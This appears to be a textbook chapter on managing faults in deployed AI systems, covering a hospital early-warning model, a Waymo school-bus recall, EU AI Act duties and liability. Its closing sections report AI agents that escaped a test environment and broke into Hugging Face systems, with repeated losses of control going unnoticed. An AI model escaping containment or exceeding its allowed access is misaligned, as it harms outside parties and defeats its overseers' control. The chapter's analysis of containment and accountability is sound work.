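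Starting small limits harm mainly after a fault is detected. Suppose the managers need to see 25 deteriorating patients to recognise the fault. It would take a month to see that many in one hospital and a day and a half across all 20, but in either case the model will miss seven or eight more of them than expected. If the managers then take another 90 days to decide what to do and reverse the rollout, the model will miss about 22 more patients than expected during that time in one hospital, or 450 across all 20.

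The formula assumes a steady rate of harm, so it underestimates the harm from faults that get worse over time. If nurses gradually stop checking patients without alarms, there will be more harm in the tenth month than in the first.

The managers can suspend the model without proof of a fault. By the same calculation as for the launch, suspending it is better once the chance of failure is above one third. The costs of switching back and forth raise that threshold somewhat, but a manager who insists on being 95% sure will keep running models that are probably faulty.

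### Four ways to stop

| Method | What people do | What they need in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Replace the deployed version with an earlier one | A saved copy with its settings, and evidence that it lacks the fault |
| Restriction | Stop using the system for some cases | Records that identify those cases, and another way to handle them |
| Fallback | Return to the earlier procedure | Staff, equipment and recent practice |
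| Withdrawal | Remove the system from all its users | A list of users, a way to reach them, and contracts that allow it |

A company that runs the software itself can roll it back quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o in April 2025. The hospital group has no earlier version to restore. Even if the developer had one, that version would probably have been trained on data from the same hospitals and have the same fault.

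Restricting the model could work better than switching it off. Suppose the cause is age, so the model catches 95% of deteriorating patients under 75 and 35% of older ones. If the hospitals used it only for the younger patients and had nurses check the rest on rounds, they would miss about 156 patients a month, compared with 200 using rounds alone and 250 using the model alone. Restricted use would also produce about 240 false alarms, but these are only as bad as missing 13 patients.

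This works only if age is the cause. If the cause is beta blockers, younger patients who take them would still be in danger. Nobody will know which it is on the day of the alert, so the managers should restore the rounds everywhere first and bring the model back for younger patients once the records support it.

A fallback also gets weaker with time. Nurses who have not done night rounds for two years will be slower at them, and newer nurses may never have done them. The group could maintain the skill by running the wards without the model one night a month.

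### What cannot be undone

Restoring an earlier version of an AI system changes what it does next, but a patient whose treatment started too late because of the system's error may never recover. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers set during training, also can't delete other people's copies.

The same is true of information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Shutting down the agents and changing the passwords cannot undo that access.

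Withdrawing a system can also harm people who have come to rely on it. For example, someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be distressed to lose it. An organisation can reduce this harm by giving notice and offering a substitute, but a dangerous fault may leave no time for either.

When harm is permanent, fast reversal protects only the people the fault has not yet reached. The people exposed first depend on precautions taken before launch, which is a reason to put more effort into silent running and small first stages when mistakes cannot be corrected.

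### A robotaxi recall

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A video of the incident circulated, and the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. By 17 November, Waymo had updated the software in its cars.

The school district in Austin, Texas, which films passing traffic from its buses, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. It said five came in November, after Waymo had told it that new software would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools while pupils got on and off buses. Waymo kept operating, and argued that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

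In December, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. In the United States, a recall is a notice of a safety defect together with a remedy, and the remedy can be just a software update. Austin reported further violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry.

Eight weeks passed between the Atlanta incident and the completed update. Sending software to 3,000 cars is quick, so most of that time probably went into finding the fault and writing a correction. The violations in Austin show that dangerous behaviour may continue well after a company installs its fix, and the time to reverse ends only when that behaviour stops. The restriction the district wanted did not require finding the fault first. Waymo's safety record is a good argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, but a much weaker one against keeping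 them away from school buses for a few hours a day.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even if the model worked as well as it did in testing, it would miss 100 patients a month. This is residual risk, the risk that remains after all chosen precautions. The managers accepted this risk when they launched the model, whether or not anyone wrote that down.

The person who accepts a residual risk for an organisation should understand it and have the power to refuse it. The analyst who tested the model may understand the risk best, but she cannot hire night staff. The chief executive can, but may have read only a one-page summary. In the hospital group, the medical director would be a reasonable choice, provided she sees the analyst's figures and can delay the launch.

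Her acceptance should also have limits. She might accept up to 118 missed patients a month, the top of the normal range, for one year, and only while the patients resemble those in the developer's test. A count of 250 would then exceed her limit, and the model would be switched off unless she made a new decision to keep it. Without a stated limit, managers can treat each bad month as part of the risk they accepted at the start.

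She accepts the risk only on the organisation's behalf, but the patients bear it. Most of them have never heard of her, so her signature does not provide the fairness that Hansson's rule requires.

The EU's AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be judged acceptable (Article 9). The developer can choose who makes that judgment, but it must set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff (Article 17).

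### Developer and hospital

The developer and the hospitals need each other's information to contain a fault well. The developer knows how it trained the model, hears from all its customers and can change the product, while the hospitals know their patients and can switch the model off immediately.

The AI Act divides the work in a similar way. Under Article 20, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the organisations using it. Under Article 26, those organisations must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. A hospital therefore could not keep using a dangerous model while the developer looked for the cause. If a hospital substantially modifies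 the model, it takes on the developer's duties.

A contract can fill in what the law leaves open, such as how soon the developer must pass on a warning from another customer. But a supplier can also use a contract to push all the risk onto a small hospital that has no means of testing the product.

### Repair

The hospitals owe patients the system missed an honest account of what happened and any treatment that could still help. Staff can find these patients only if there are records of every score, including those that set off no alarm. Article 26 sets a six-month minimum for keeping a system's logs. If a fault went unnoticed for a year, a hospital that kept only the minimum would have lost the records of about half the people affected.

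Compensation is harder because we can estimate how many patients the model harmed but can't tell which ones. Suppose 100 of the 250 patients missed in a month suffer lasting harm. The night rounds would have given early warning of 60 of them, and early warning prevents the harm in half of cases. Replacing the rounds therefore caused the harm in about 30 of the 100 cases.

Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. There is only a 30% chance that the group caused any given patient's injury, so all 100 claims could fail, even though the group almost certainly caused serious harm. Paying all 100 patients in full would charge the group for 70 injuries it did not cause. Paying each patient 30% of the full amount would make the total about right, though each would get too much or too little. Some American states allow a similar claim for a lost chance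 of recovery, but English courts have refused it in medical negligence. The group could also set up a proportional payment scheme voluntarily.

The model also catches some patients whom the rounds would have missed. That matters when the group decides whether to keep the model, but it doesn't reduce what the group owes to the injured, because one patient's recovery does not compensate another.

In the EU, patients may also have a claim against the developer. A 2024 directive requires member states to treat software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a defect without being at fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients must normally prove the defect, but a court can presume one if a defect is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

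### Legal duties in December 2026

The main AI laws differ in whom they cover and when they start:

| Law | Who has the duty | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Developers and users of systems for listed purposes, such as credit scoring | Risk management, human oversight and correction of faults | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex I | Developers and users of AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
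| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Report them within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of such models | Annual independent audits | 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems. It cites missing technical standards and late national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, adds that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

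The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to two other duties, monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73), because the postponement does not mention them. They may have little effect yet, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

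This exemption also covers later copies of the same model, as long as the design doesn't change. A developer could therefore avoid the new duties by selling its first copy before the deadline. It would also have a reason to delay major improvements, including some that would make the product safer.

Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the postponement in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. The delay is easier to defend if the standards are ready by the new dates. The Commission also has to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves developers of Annex III systems three months to use it.

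The European Commission's *Article 73* requires developers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. They must report within 15 days of when they or the organisation using the system become aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning for the authorities and clear accountability among the purposes of these reports. Because every limit runs from awareness, the rule shortens the time after detection but does not address faults that nobody notices.

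The hospital group's model would probably count as a medical device. For such devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to the text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. Deaths and injuries come under the separate reporting rules for medical devices.

The American state laws in the table would not cover the hospital group or a small developer, because they are aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California's law, as passed in 2025, counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of either. A developer whose agents break into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not have to report the break-in as loss of control.

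### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after removing safeguards that its public models have.

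The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably", and so uses technological uncertainty as evidence against the company. It argues that a company that knows it cannot predict its models has all the more reason to contain them. This would answer a developer's defence that it could not have foreseen what hundreds of agents would do together. Matthias's account of the responsibility gap does not allow for this reasoning, because he took unpredictability to excuse the maker.

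Much of the complaint concerns detection, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. A shutdown procedure helps only once a company notices the problem, so even a good one would have made little difference during the attack.

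The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances (interference with rights that a community shares). The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every customer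 whom OpenAI had misled about safety. For other developers, the orders may matter more than the penalties, because they would show what a court considers adequate containment.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it since the attack. It has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

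The point about other labs could help OpenAI if it shows that the company was as careful as anyone knew how to be. But a problem that every lab has identified is also easier to foresee. American judges have long held in negligence cases that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, for example, a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them. The improvements since July are evidence about future risk, but they don't explain why OpenAI did not have them in place before the attack.

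The state has a strong case on foreseeability if it can prove the earlier warnings, and a weaker one if the warnings are clear only in hindsight. It does not have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular attack. A public-interest nonprofit had already sued over the same attack. It too claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.
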